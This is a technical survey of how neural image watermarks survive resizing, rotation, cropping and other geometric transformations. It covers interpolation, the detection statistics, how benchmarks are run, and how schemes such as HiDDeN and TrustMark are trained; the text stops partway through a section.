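# Robustness of neural-network watermarks to resampling and geometric transformations

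## What resampling and rotation do to a watermark

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in an image, a recording or a piece of software so that its owner can recognize it later. Neural networks write and read most recent image watermarks. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, report that Google's system has already marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Neural networks also carry watermarks themselves, since a company that has paid to train a network may want to prove that it owns a copy.

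People often crop or straighten watermarked images, and websites and messaging apps shrink them. Most of these operations compute a new set of pixels from the old one. A watermark is robust to resampling and geometric transformations if it remains readable afterward. Many watermarks that survive compression and noise do not survive these changes.

### The parts of a watermarking system

*Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual neural arrangement, in which one network, the embedder, writes the watermark and another, the extractor, reads it. The embedder takes an image and a string of bits and produces a faint pattern, which it adds to the image. The extractor takes a copy of the result, possibly altered, and gives a value between 0 and 1 for each bit, which a threshold turns into 0 or 1. The watermarked image is x + αδ, where x is the original image, δ is the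 pattern and α sets its strength. A larger α makes the watermark easier to read but also easier to see.

The payload is the number of message bits that a watermark carries. The version of Google's system that Gowal and colleagues tested holds 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels, which is ample for an identifier that points to a database entry. Watermarks that carry a message are called multi-bit, while a zero-bit watermark can only be detected as present or absent. Any multi-bit scheme can also be used to detect presence if the owner writes the same message into every image and later checks whether the number of matching bits reaches a threshold.

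A key is a secret, separate from the message, that a person needs in order to write or read the watermark even when the algorithm is public. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, define it as the secret from which a scheme derives the hidden pattern, for example the directions or positions that carry the bits. The extractor returns the message when given the right key and should return random bits otherwise. Modern neural schemes for images mostly have no key, which Gesny and Giboulot (2026) call a fatal flaw in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*. They argue that relying on a secret network violates Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025)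 is less critical, holding that the extractor's private weights can serve as the key.

### Where a neural watermark can sit

A post-hoc watermark is added to a finished image, whether the image came from a camera or a generator. A generation-time watermark is added while a generator makes the image. Tree-Ring, for instance, puts a ring-shaped pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, and reads it back by inversion, which means running the model backwards to estimate that noise. Stable Signature retrains the last stage of the generator so that every image it makes carries the watermark.

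Researchers disagree on whether generation-time or post-hoc watermarks are better. *Watermarking across Modalities* calls generation-time watermarks more robust and more secure, and Cao and colleagues hold that post-hoc watermarks are vulnerable to geometric transformations because they are not embedded as the image is generated. Google nevertheless chose a post-hoc scheme. (Cao and colleagues list its system as a generation-time one, but Gowal and colleagues, who built it, describe a separate network applied to finished images.) Gowal and colleagues give mostly practical reasons: one post-hoc scheme works with every present and future generator, while a generation-time scheme is tied to a particular model, and inversion makes reading the watermark slow. Post-hoc watermarking does reduce image quality somewhat, which certain generation-time schemes avoid altogether. When a watermark is added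 does little to determine whether it survives geometric transformations. *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (Fernandez, Souček and colleagues, 2025) notes that simple translations can defeat Tree-Ring and a horizontal flip can defeat Stable Signature, both generation-time schemes.

The second place is a network's behavior. The owner can train the network to give chosen answers to a small set of unusual inputs, called the trigger set, and later test a suspect copy with those inputs without seeing its interior. *EditMark* (2025) calls this black-box watermarking and distinguishes it from box-free watermarking, in which the network's ordinary outputs carry the signal and no special input is needed. Box-free watermarking needs outputs with plenty of room for a signal, so it suits networks that produce images, as *ChainMarks* (2025) points out. The third place is the weights,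 the numbers that a network acquires in training. They can hold a larger payload, but the owner has to inspect them directly, which is impossible when a rival offers the copy only as an online service.

Scaling and rotation act on pixels when the watermark is in an image or when trigger inputs or outputs are images. If the watermark is in a network's weights, they act on the parameters and follow different rules.

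### How a program computes the new pixels

Suppose a program shrinks an image to 0.7 of its width. Moving each old pixel to its new address would work badly, since the moved pixels would land unevenly and, in an enlargement, leave holes. Programs therefore work backwards. For each pixel of the new image, the documentation of OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, explains, the program computes the coordinates of a "donor" in the old image and copies the value from there:

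new(x, y) = old(f(x, y), g(x, y))

The functions f and g are the inverse of the transformation the user asked for. If the user shrinks an image to 70% of its width, pixel 10 in a row of the new image comes from position 10 / 0.7, or about 14.29, in the old row (real programs also add a small offset for pixel centers). There is no pixel at that position, so the program has to interpolate.

To sample at position 14.29, nearest-neighbor interpolation copies pixel 14. Bilinear interpolation weights the two neighbors by how close they are, taking 0.71 of pixel 14 and 0.29 of pixel 15. In two dimensions it does this along both axes, so it uses four pixels. Bicubic interpolation fits a smoother curve through a square of sixteen pixels. According to the comparison in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), it generally gives the best-looking result of the three and takes the most time.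 Flips, quarter turns and shifts by a whole number of pixels need no interpolation because they move every pixel exactly onto another pixel's position.

All three methods compute each new pixel as a weighted sum of old pixels. Apart from rounding, resampling x + αδ therefore gives the resampled image plus α times the resampled pattern, so we can analyze the watermark separately from the image.

If a watermark alternates between +1 and −1 from one pixel to the next, halving the row by averaging pixels in pairs reduces the watermark to zero, and no extractor can recover it. The coarser repeating pattern +1, +1, −1, −1 becomes +1, −1, which keeps its full strength at half the width, but only if the pairs line up with the stripes. If the pairs start one pixel later, each contains one +1 and one −1, and this pattern also averages to zero. Stripes four pixels wide are safer. With the same one-pixel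 shift, they become +1, 0, −1, 0, which is weaker but still detectable.

Averaging pixels before discarding some of them is a simple form of smoothing. Without smoothing, shrinking the image turns the watermark's fine detail into false coarse detail, an effect called aliasing. For example, if the watermark alternates +1, −1, +1, −1, keeping every second pixel leaves +1, +1, or −1, −1 if the program starts one pixel later. The alternation becomes an even brightening or darkening that the original did not contain.

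To prevent aliasing, the smoothing filter has to widen as the reduction grows. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank a picture of a circle by a factor of eight to check whether common software does this. The Python library PIL widened its filter. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch, at the default settings of the time, did not, and their output looked much like that of a program that simply drops pixels. All four used the same filter names: bilinear, bicubic, and Lanczos, which approximates the ideal smoothing filter more closely. Parmar and colleagues also shrank photographs of faces and enlarged them again. The widening filters recovered the originals more accurately, especially at large reductions. "Resized to half" is therefore an incomplete description of a watermark test, because one library can erase a fine pattern that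 another turns into a false one.

The design of many current embedders gives the watermark some protection against resampling. They shrink the image to a fixed size, often 256 by 256 pixels, compute the pattern there, and enlarge the pattern to fit the original. On a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, the finest detail of such a watermark is about four pixels across, so shrinking the photograph to half its width does the watermark little damage.

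### One matrix for the common transformations

Scaling changes an image's size, rotation turns it about a point, and translation slides it. Cropping keeps a rectangle and throws away the rest, and flipping mirrors the image. Shear slides each row sideways by an amount proportional to its height in the image, so a rectangle becomes a slanted parallelogram. A perspective transformation makes parallel lines converge, as in a photo of a poster taken from one side.

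A single 3-by-3 matrix, a homography, describes where each of these sends a point. Write its rows as (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, 1). The point (x, y) then goes to

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

When a = e = 1 and every other letter is zero, no point moves. Scaling changes a and e, and translation sets c and f. A horizontal flip about the center sets a to −1, and a shear makes b or d nonzero. Rotation by an angle θ sets a and e to cos θ, b to −sin θ and d to sin θ. In all of these, g and h stay at zero, so the division has no effect. A perspective change makes g or h nonzero. Cropping is a translation, because the corner of the kept rectangle becomes the new origin, and a scaling follows if the program enlarges the rectangle to the old size. The matrix records only where points go, so it doesn't record the pixels that a crop discards.

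Applying two transformations in succession is equivalent to multiplying their matrices, so a crop, a rotation and a perspective change together can still be described by eight numbers. Four points are enough to find these numbers, provided no three lie on a line, because each point and its destination give two equations. Fernandez and colleagues use this in their system for undoing transformations. A network estimates where the four corners of the altered image lay in the original, and the system calculates the matrix from those positions.

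Their method uses coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image whatever its size in pixels, so resizing a whole image does not change them. The method therefore cannot detect resizing, but it seldom needs to, because an extractor that first brings every input to a fixed size finds the pattern of a resized image in its usual place. Older designs such as HiDDeN, a neural scheme from 2018, lack this advantage, and so does Tree-Ring when a generator works at several resolutions.

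In *CASIAL*, Qiu, Fang and Chang (2026) also test distortions that the matrix does not cover: elastic deformation, which bends the image unevenly, and a jigsaw, which cuts the image into 64 tiles and shuffles them.

### Weakening, displacement and removal

Resampling and rotation can harm a watermark in three ways. They can weaken it, as averaging does to a fine pattern. They can move its parts away from where the extractor reads them, which is called desynchronization. They can also remove part of the image, along with any watermark data stored there.

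Displacement is the least intuitive of these, because extraction can fail while the signal is intact. An extractor might multiply each value it receives by the value it expects at that position, then add up the products. With the earlier pattern +1, +1, −1, −1, an undisturbed watermark scores 4. If the repeating pattern shifts by one pixel, the extractor receives +1, −1, −1, +1. Every value is still at full strength, but the score is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for an unmarked row of zeros. A shift of two pixels gives −4, which is as strong as the original score but indicates the opposite bit. A neural extractor is more flexible than this sum, but one that ties each bit to a place has the same weakness, and Qiu and colleagues observe that its decoding fails "even when the signal is still present".

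Most real operations do more than one kind of harm.

| Operation | Weakening | Displacement | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing the whole image | When the image shrinks | Only if the extractor has no fixed input size | None |
| Rotation | Mild; none at quarter turns | Yes, growing with distance from the center | Corners, if the frame keeps its shape |
| Translation | Only for fractions of a pixel | Yes, equal everywhere | A strip at the edge |
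| Cropping | Only if resizing follows | Yes | Yes |
| Flipping | None | Yes | None |
| Shear | Mild | Yes, growing with distance from a fixed line | Parts that leave the frame |
| Perspective | Uneven, worst where the image shrinks | Yes, uneven | Parts that leave the frame |
| Blanking a region | None | None | Yes |

Fernandez and colleagues point out that two well-known schemes, MBRS and CIN, were trained on "fake cropping", which pastes the kept rectangle onto a black canvas at its old position. This removes part of the image without shifting the rest, so a watermark that withstands it may still fail after an ordinary crop.

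Displacement and loss also require different remedies. Someone who knows the transformation matrix can apply its inverse to put a displaced watermark back, but this interpolates the image a second time. An inverse can't restore a pattern that averaging has erased or pixels that a crop has discarded. The watermark needs coarser detail, more strength, or several copies of each bit in different parts of the image to withstand those losses.

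Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, measured the three kinds of harm separately. Their scheme divides an image of 256 by 256 pixels into square blocks and writes one bit into each; with 64 bits, a block is 32 pixels wide. The extractor trained only on undistorted images, so the results show how the harm occurs rather than how well the best current systems perform. Halving the brightness and cropping to half the area changed the pixel values by practically the same amount, but the extractor misread 0.01 percent of the bits after the darkening and 49.3 percent after the crop, where guessing gives 50. Removal alone would cause an error rate of about 25 percent, because the extractor would have to guess the bits in the missing half of the image but could read the rest correctly. Most of the remaining error must therefore come from what the crop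 did to the half that was still there.

Blanking a fifth of the image should corrupt a tenth of the bits, and across four payloads the measured error was 9.0 to 10.2 percent. The error from displacement depended on block size. Rotating the image by 10 degrees moves its corners about 32 pixels, the width of one block in the 64-bit version, and barely moves points near the center. After this rotation, the extractor misread 22 percent of the bits in that version and 44 percent with 16-pixel blocks. With 2-pixel blocks, it did no better than chance.

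Bistroń and Piotrowski give two conflicting explanations for why shrinking an image damages its watermark. They list rescaling to 0.7, which caused 47.5 percent errors in the 64-bit version, among the operations that displace the blocks. Elsewhere in the same work, they say rescaling leaves the blocks in position but softens each one. Their other measurements support the second explanation. A Gaussian blur, which does not move the blocks, caused 48.9 percent errors with the same extractor, while enlarging by half, which loses little detail, caused errors below 0.1 percent in a 1,024-bit version of the scheme. If the second explanation is right, a modest reduction can ruin a watermark through softening alone, and knowing the exact scale would not help the extractor.

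## How survival is measured

After a 10-degree rotation, Bistroń and Piotrowski's extractor misread 22 percent of a 64-bit message, or about 14 bits. Whether the watermark survived depends on its purpose. It is useless as a database identifier, because a number with 14 wrong bits leads to the wrong entry or to none. It is still strong evidence that the image carries a watermark, because an unmarked image would match 50 or more of the 64 bits only about 3.5 times in a million.

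### Four measures

The bit error rate is the share of message bits that the extractor misreads. Random guessing gives a rate of about 0.5. Many papers instead report bit accuracy, which is one minus the bit error rate.

The word error rate, a much stricter measure, is the share of messages with at least one wrong bit. If every bit independently has a 1 percent chance of error, 47 percent of 64-bit messages and 92 percent of 256-bit messages contain a mistake. Error-correcting codes repair some of these mistakes but use up part of the payload. TrustMark, a neural scheme from 2023, transmits 100 bits, but only 61 of them carry the message in the version that *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested.

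The p-value is the probability that an unmarked image would match the expected message at least as well as the image being tested. A small p-value means chance is a poor explanation for the match.

The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of watermarked images whose detector score reaches a set threshold. The tester sets the threshold by choosing how often an unmarked image may be wrongly detected as watermarked. Even zero-bit watermarks, which carry no message, have a detection rate, so the measure can be used to compare schemes of every kind.

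### Deriving the threshold

Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, set the false-positive rate at one in a million. They argue that keeping to this modest rate under every attack matters more than reaching 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under a few. At that rate, a large platform would still get about a thousand false alarms from a billion unmarked images.

To find the threshold, suppose that an extractor returns a fair, independent coin flip for each bit of an unmarked image. The probability that at least k of n bits match the expected message is then

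P(k, n) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. The threshold is the smallest k for which P(k, n) is at most one in a million.

For a 32-bit message there is one way to match all the bits, 32 ways to miss one and 496 ways to miss two. These 529 outcomes, out of 2³² or about 4.3 billion, have a combined probability of 0.12 in a million. Allowing a third miss adds 4,960 outcomes and raises the probability to 1.28 in a million, which is too high. The threshold is therefore 30 of 32. The same calculation gives very different thresholds for other payloads:

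| Payload (bits) | Matches needed | Share of the message |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | No threshold is strict enough | – |
| 32 | 30 | 94% |
| 64 | 51 | 80% |
| 100 | 74 | 74% |
| 256 | 167 | 65% |
| 1,024 | 589 | 58% |

A 16-bit payload is too short to meet the standard, because even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries. The shortest payload that can meet it is 20 bits, all of which must match. A 256-bit watermark can still be detected with a third of its bits wrong. The rotated 64-bit watermark, with about 50 matching bits, misses its threshold by one bit.

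### Equal accuracy at different payloads

A bit accuracy of 80 percent thus means failure at 32 bits and easy detection at 256. Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2024), in *Video Seal*, propose two ways to put different payloads on one scale. One is the p-value, which they calculate with the formula above and report as a logarithm, so that a threshold of one in a million becomes −6. The other is the expected capacity, the number of bits that an ideal error-correcting code could deliver at the observed error rate p:

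capacity = n × (1 − h(p)), with h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The function h measures the uncertainty that errors leave in each bit. It is 0 when the extractor makes no errors and 1 when it guesses. A 64-bit scheme with 99 percent accuracy has an expected capacity of 58.8 bits, and a 128-bit scheme with 90 percent accuracy has 68.0 bits. The p-values give the same ranking. The probability of matching at least 63 of 64 bits by chance is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the probability of matching at least 115 of 128 is about 7 × 10⁻²².

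Both formulas treat every bit as equally likely to be wrong, which is inaccurate for some geometric damage, such as a rotation that leaves the bits near the center of the image intact. Suppose the extractor reads 36 of 64 bits correctly and guesses the other 28 at random. The bit error rate is then 22 percent and the formula gives a capacity of about 15.5 bits, but a code designed to rely on the central bits could carry 36.

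### Whether unmarked images give fair bits

The threshold depends on the coin-flip assumption, which can fail if the owner writes one fixed message into every image, as a company might do to label its output. For example, if the extractor returns the same 32 bits for every unmarked image, the detector flags either all unmarked images or none. The number of matches would still follow the binomial formula if the owner drew a new random message for each image.

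Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) checked the assumption in *WARP*, a large benchmark, by running TrustMark's extractor on 100,000 unmarked photographs. A statistical test showed that the bits were not perfectly fair and independent, but at false-positive rates of 1 percent and below, the detection rates calculated from the formula differed only slightly from the measured rates. However, the researchers used random messages, which is the favorable case. Their sample is also too small to confirm a false-positive rate of one in a million, which they estimate would take at least ten million images.

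Gesny and Giboulot first "whiten" the extractor's outputs, which removes the correlations between them, rather than assume the bits are fair. Kazempourradi and colleagues compare the bits from unmarked images with dozens of unrelated messages and find the matches consistent with the formula, though they note that this cannot prove independence. They also calculate that a tester needs 3,688 unmarked images without a single false alarm to establish a false-positive rate below one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence. For a rate below one in a million, the tester needs about 3.7 million. Compressed or cropped copies of one photograph do not count as separate images, because they tend to pass or fail together.

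The formula also applies only to a detector that looks for one expected message. TrustMark's built-in detector accepts any valid codeword, and in the same tests it flagged 5.9 to 15.3 percent of unmarked images as watermarked, depending on the variant.

Zero-bit schemes often have no formula for the detection threshold, so testers set it from a sample of unmarked images. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) describes thresholds set to give a 1 percent false-alarm rate on 100 images. On 500 other images, the same thresholds gave rates of 1.7 percent for Tree-Ring and up to 3.4 percent for another scheme. A 1 percent threshold set from 100 images depends on the one or two highest scores.

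### Searching over rotations

An extractor that cannot read a rotated image might turn it back by one degree, then two, and so on, and report the best match. Each attempt gives an unmarked image another chance to match by accident. If one reading has a false-positive rate of α, the rate for L readings can be as high as L × α. Trying 360 angles at each of four sizes takes 1,440 readings, which can raise a rate of one in a million to roughly one in 700.

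The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of the L readings at α / L. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) apply it to synchronization searches in *Rethinking Visual Provenance* and also work through a case with 1,440 candidates, where the level for each reading falls to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. At that level, a 32-bit watermark must match in all 32 bits instead of 30, so it tolerates no bit errors. A 256-bit watermark needs 177 matches instead of 167, so it still tolerates 79 errors.

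The correction does not require independent readings, as *ByteMark* (2026) proves for a text watermark with the same statistical problem. When readings overlap, however, the correction is stricter than necessary. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) reports false alarms 5.4 and 9.5 times rarer than the target after a search through overlapping stretches of DNA. Images rotated by 10 and 11 degrees are also similar, so a search over rotations probably loses some detection power in the same way. *ByteMark* offers an alternative that avoids this loss. For images, it involves running the whole search on many unmarked images, recording the best score for each, and setting the threshold from those scores.

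If a system estimates the rotation without using the expected message, undoes it and reads the watermark once, it makes only a single test, so none of this applies.

### What a test must state

"Crop, 50 percent" can mean at least two things. Kazempourradi and colleagues keep 50 percent of each side, which leaves a quarter of the picture. One of the standard crops in the Video Seal tests keeps 50 percent of the area, or about 71 percent of each side. A usable description also gives the crop's position, because trimming one edge shifts the picture within the frame, while a centered crop keeps its middle in place. For resizing, the reader needs to know the scale, the interpolation method, the software, and whether the tester enlarged the image again before reading the watermark.

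Researchers who test cropping should also state whether the crop moves the pixels it keeps. MBRS and CIN were trained on crops that black out the surroundings but leave the kept pixels in place. When Fernandez and colleagues applied geometric changes to photographs, both schemes had an average bit accuracy of 0.52, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.95 for MBRS and 0.91 for CIN when only colors, contrast and sharpness changed. Both schemes would have appeared robust to cropping in a benchmark that used blacked-out crops.

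Rotating an image leaves empty corners, which a tester can handle in several ways. If a square image keeps its frame, a 10-degree rotation leaves about 7 percent of the frame blank and pushes the same amount of the picture outside it. Enlarging the frame to fit the whole picture makes each side 16 percent longer, so the picture must also be shrunk for an extractor with a fixed input size. Cropping to the largest upright square without blank areas keeps only 75 percent of the original area. People straightening a photograph usually use this last method, which combines rotation with cropping. Leaving the corners black also makes the test easier, because a neural extractor could infer the angle from their shape.

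Resolution also affects survival, because halving a large photograph damages a pattern computed at a fixed size less than halving a small one does. Gesny and Giboulot run all their comparisons at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

They also hold visual quality constant, since any scheme can look more robust if its developer makes the watermark stronger. Their measure is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. With MSE as the average squared difference between corresponding pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, it is

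PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

in decibels, and higher values mean closer images. They scale every watermark to 42 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of two brightness levels per pixel. Equal PSNR does not guarantee equal visibility, however. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that viewers notice structured patterns in flat regions, and they prefer a measure that models what an observer sees when flipping between two images.

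Finally, researchers should report which transformations the networks were trained on. Video Seal's training included rotations of up to 10 degrees and crops that kept at least 70 percent of each side. A good result at 10 degrees shows that the training worked, but only a test with a larger angle or a different transformation can show whether the robustness extends beyond it. Bistroń and Piotrowski therefore label each test by its relation to training, distinguishing new distortions from familiar ones at new settings. They also want the measured severity reported with the error rate, because the same nominal setting can cause different amounts of damage in different software. However, severity is hard to measure for geometric changes.

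### Why pixel differences misjudge geometry

PSNR compares pixels in the same position, so it can penalize a shift that nobody would see. If a checkerboard of single black and white pixels moves sideways by one pixel, every black pixel lands on a white one and PSNR falls to 0 decibels, the worst possible value. Photographs are smoother, so the effect is smaller, but a one-pixel shift still gives a PSNR of 28 decibels where neighboring pixels typically differ by 10 brightness levels. Random noise of the same strength gives the same PSNR and is plainly visible.

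PSNR counts displacement as damage, which distorts comparisons between attacks. Researchers often plot the harm to the watermark against the harm to the picture, and a slight rotation then appears to damage the picture badly even though it may barely reduce its quality. Abud and colleagues warn that SSIM, which compares local structure instead of single pixels, does not capture the quality of rotated and cropped images well either, and they add measures that judge the altered image by itself. Pixel differences predict just as poorly whether a watermark will survive, as Bistroń and Piotrowski's darkened and cropped images showed.

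### Average and worst case

An average over several transformations may not match the result for any individual image. Fernandez and colleagues averaged their results over flips, crops, resizes, rotations and perspective changes. TrustMark's average bit accuracy was 0.65, and the average base-10 logarithm of its p-value was −8.5, well past the −6 required for detection. But an image with 65 of 100 matching bits has a p-value of about 0.002, or −2.8 as a logarithm. The two averages would be consistent if TrustMark decoded around 30 percent of the altered images almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest.

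The choice of transformation parameters can determine the result. If a scheme detects the watermark in every image rotated by up to 10 degrees and in none rotated further, its detection rate is 100 percent in a test at 5 and 10 degrees, but 50 percent in a test at 5, 10, 20 and 40 degrees. Its worst-case detection rate between 0 and 45 degrees is zero.

"Worst case" also needs a definition, since it can mean either the detection rate at the single angle where the fewest images survive or the share of images that survive every angle. If half the images fail only at 3 degrees and the other half only at 7, the lowest detection rate at any one angle is 50 percent, but no image survives the whole range. The second definition is the right one when an attacker can try several angles on each image and check the result. For a company worried about ordinary users, an average is more informative, if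 it weights each angle by how often it occurs in practice. Most published averages weight the test settings equally, which matches neither situation.

### From StirMark to official requirements

Shared tests of watermark robustness go back to StirMark in the late 1990s. StirMark, a protocol for testing schemes developed by others, standardized a set of attacks, including compression, filtering, noise and geometric transformations. It also called for robustness and visual quality to be judged together. WAVES, published in 2024, tested three watermarks against 20 attacks and added two newer kinds of attack: regeneration, in which a generative model redraws the image, and adversarial attacks, which compute a small perturbation to mislead the extractor. It estimated false-positive rates from a reference set of unmarked images.

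Tests from 2026 cover far more schemes or apply stricter statistics, but those with stricter statistics do not always include harder geometric transformations. Kazempourradi and colleagues fix the decision rule before measuring robustness, count each source image once, and report the worst-performing group of images alongside the average. Their 14 image transformations include resizing and centered crops but no rotation, flip or perspective change. Gesny and Giboulot omit geometric transformations, arguing that synchronization can be added to any scheme.

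The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) commits its signatories to robustness against mirroring, cropping, enlarging and shrinking, rotation, and changes of aspect ratio. It also lists screenshots, printing and scanning, and filming a screen, and it requires an assessment of deliberate attacks. About 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission. The code is voluntary, but the legal duty behind it is binding and has applied to new AI systems since August 2, 2026 and, after a postponement, to older ones since December 2.

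The code gives no angles, crop sizes or scales, and no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate. Two companies could therefore both report robustness to rotation when one had tested 2 degrees and the other 45. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied content and use the same measures after the transformations. Until recognized benchmarks exist, they may rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities can review. The requirements apply to a provider's marking techniques in combination, normally a watermark plus signed metadata, so the watermark alone need not survive every listed transformation.

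## The view that a network can learn to survive the transformations

The obvious remedy for an extractor that cannot read rotated images is to train it on them. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) made the general case for this approach in *HiDDeN*, which introduced the first scheme to train the embedder and the extractor together. Earlier designers chose by hand which pixels or frequencies to alter, so a new kind of distortion could require a new algorithm. Zhu and colleagues argued that the designer of a trained scheme only has to retrain it with the new distortion included.

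Another advantage of training a network to survive geometric transformations is that the designer doesn't need to know what kind of pattern survives a rotation. Uneven bending is no harder to include in training than rotation. One network can learn to cope with weakening, displacement and removal of the watermark at once. It also runs only once per image, so the false-positive rate needs no correction for a search over angles.

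### How HiDDeN learns

HiDDeN's encoder (the embedder) takes a photograph and a 30-bit message. It copies the whole message to every pixel position before computing the watermark, so that any part of the image can carry any bit. A noise layer then distorts the watermarked image, and the decoder (the extractor) tries to recover the message from the distorted image. A third network, the adversary, predicts whether an image carries a watermark.

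Training minimizes a loss with two parts, one for the message and one for the image:

loss = message error + (0.7 × pixel error + 0.001 × adversary term)

The message error is the average squared difference between the embedded bits and the decoded values. The pixel error is the same measure applied to the original and watermarked images, and the adversary term depends on how easily the adversary detects the watermark. A stronger watermark makes the message easier to recover but changes the image more, so the weights on these terms determine the compromise between message accuracy and image quality.

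After each batch of images, the training program calculates how a small change in each network weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because the noise layer sits between the encoder and the decoder, the encoder shifts toward patterns that remain readable after distortion, and the decoder gets better at reading distorted patterns.

Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained without noise did no better than chance on JPEG-compressed images or on crops that kept 3.5 percent of the picture. They attributed this to its having "no incentive to learn robustness". Training with simulated JPEG compression raised bit accuracy under real compression to 85 percent. A model trained on all the distortions was usually competitive with models trained on just one. The distortions did not include rotation or scaling, and Zhu and colleagues left geometric transformations to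 future work.

### Why a gradient passes through a rotation

The encoder can learn from the decoder's mistakes only if derivatives can be passed back through the noise layer. JPEG compression blocks this because it rounds numbers. A small change in a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and the encoder has nothing to learn from. HiDDeN therefore trained on smooth approximations of JPEG. *Pixel Seal* applies real compression but calculates the derivative as if the image had passed through unchanged.

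Resampling needs no such trick because the interpolation weights are themselves the derivatives. In the earlier example of shrinking a row to 70 percent, bilinear interpolation computed new pixel 10 as 0.71 of old pixel 14 plus 0.29 of old pixel 15. Suppose raising the new pixel by one unit would lower the loss by one unit. Then raising old pixel 14 by one unit lowers the loss by 0.71 through this new pixel, and raising old pixel 15 by one unit lowers it by 0.29. In a rotation, each new pixel has four such weights instead of two. The program picks the angle at random and needs no derivative for it. A pixel that leaves the frame has a weight of zero, so the encoder gets no feedback about it from that example.

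Geometric transformations are thus easier to include in training than JPEG compression, the distortion that early research on neural watermarking focused on. If extractors still fail on geometric transformations, the cause must be something other than the difficulty of including them in training.

### Rotation and scaling in the noise layer

*StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2020) took an early step by simulating the effects of printing a picture and photographing the print, including spatial distortion. The scheme recovered 95 percent of a 100-bit message in real conditions.

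Mareen, Antchougov and colleagues (2024), in *Blind Deep-Learning-Based Image Watermarking Robust Against Geometric Transformations*, added the missing transformations to HiDDeN itself. Their noise layers rescaled images to between 50 and 200 percent, moved them by 5 to 50 percent of their width and height, rotated them by 10 to 60 degrees in either direction, sheared them by 10 to 45 degrees, and mirrored them. They removed HiDDeN's crop layer, having found that a model trained without noise already read almost every bit from crops that kept at least a fifth of the image. (The crops that had defeated Zhu and colleagues' noise-free model were much smaller.)

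They trained seven specialized models, each with one distortion, and a combined model with six. The specialists' bit accuracy never fell below 65 percent under the attacks tested. That minimum is low, because detecting a 30-bit message at a false-positive rate of one in a million requires 28 matching bits, or 93 percent. The combined model far outperformed the model without noise but did worse than the specialists, especially against JPEG compression and blur. Its watermark was also the most visible, with an average structural similarity (SSIM) to the original of 0.930, compared with 0.960 to 0.980 for the specialists. Both kinds of model beat RivaGAN, an established neural scheme, under geometric attacks, but RivaGAN performed very well against compression and blur.

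The combined model's training may explain part of its deficit. Like many schemes, it trained on one randomly chosen distortion at a time. *Meta-FC* criticizes this practice because the adjustments that suit one batch can conflict with those that suit the next.

### Computing the watermark at a fixed size

Many early networks worked only on images about 200 pixels wide. Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse (2023), in *TrustMark*, removed this limit with a method that requires no retraining:

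watermarked image = x + enlarge(E(shrink(x)) − shrink(x))

The embedder E returns a complete watermarked image of 256 by 256 pixels, so subtracting the shrunken original x leaves only the pattern. The program enlarges only this pattern, so the photograph keeps all its detail. Bui and colleagues tested the method on photographs at 20 to 100 percent of their original 2K resolution, and bit accuracy varied by about 0.0001 on average. *Rotation-Invariant Spherical Watermarking via Third-Order SO(3) Representation Coupling* (2026) adapts the method for a new scheme.

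The extractor also scales every image to 256 by 256 pixels, so resizing or stretching a whole photograph leaves the pattern in its usual place. Shrinking a photograph below that size is harder to handle because it removes detail that the extractor needs.

A fixed working size does not help with cropping. If a crop keeps half of each side, the extractor enlarges what remains to fill its 256-pixel square, and the pattern appears at twice its usual size and in a different place. Rotation also remains a problem, and on photographs that are not square, resizing turns it into a mixture of rotation and shear that training on rotated square images never produces. For example, squeezing a photograph that is twice as wide as it is high into a square halves horizontal distances, so a rotation by θ becomes a transformation with the matrix rows (cos θ, −½ sin θ) and (2 sin θ, cos θ).

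TrustMark was trained on a narrow range of geometric transformations, which included horizontal flips, resizing to between 80 and 100 percent with moderate changes of shape, and crops from 256 pixels to 244, but no rotation. These gaps help explain why its bit accuracy averaged only about 0.65 when Fernandez and colleagues tested a wider range of geometric changes. Bui and colleagues also noticed that their watermark was concentrated near the center of the image, and suspected that training on crops was one reason. If so, the network learned to survive a thin trim at the edges but would do poorly if someone cropped the image to one corner.

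TrustMark's watermark became more visible as it gained robustness. With no simulated noise during training, its watermarked images had a PSNR of 53.2 decibels. Training with the strongest noise reduced this to 40.2.

### Training on what the extractor will receive

*Pixel Seal* points out that the fixed-size method trains the extractor on images unlike those it must decode in use. During ordinary training, the extractor receives a small image with a small pattern added directly to it. In use, the program has enlarged the pattern, added it to a large photograph and shrunk the result, which interpolates the pattern twice. Enlarging the pattern can also spread it from busy edges into smooth areas, where people notice it, and reveal flaws that nobody would see at 256 pixels.

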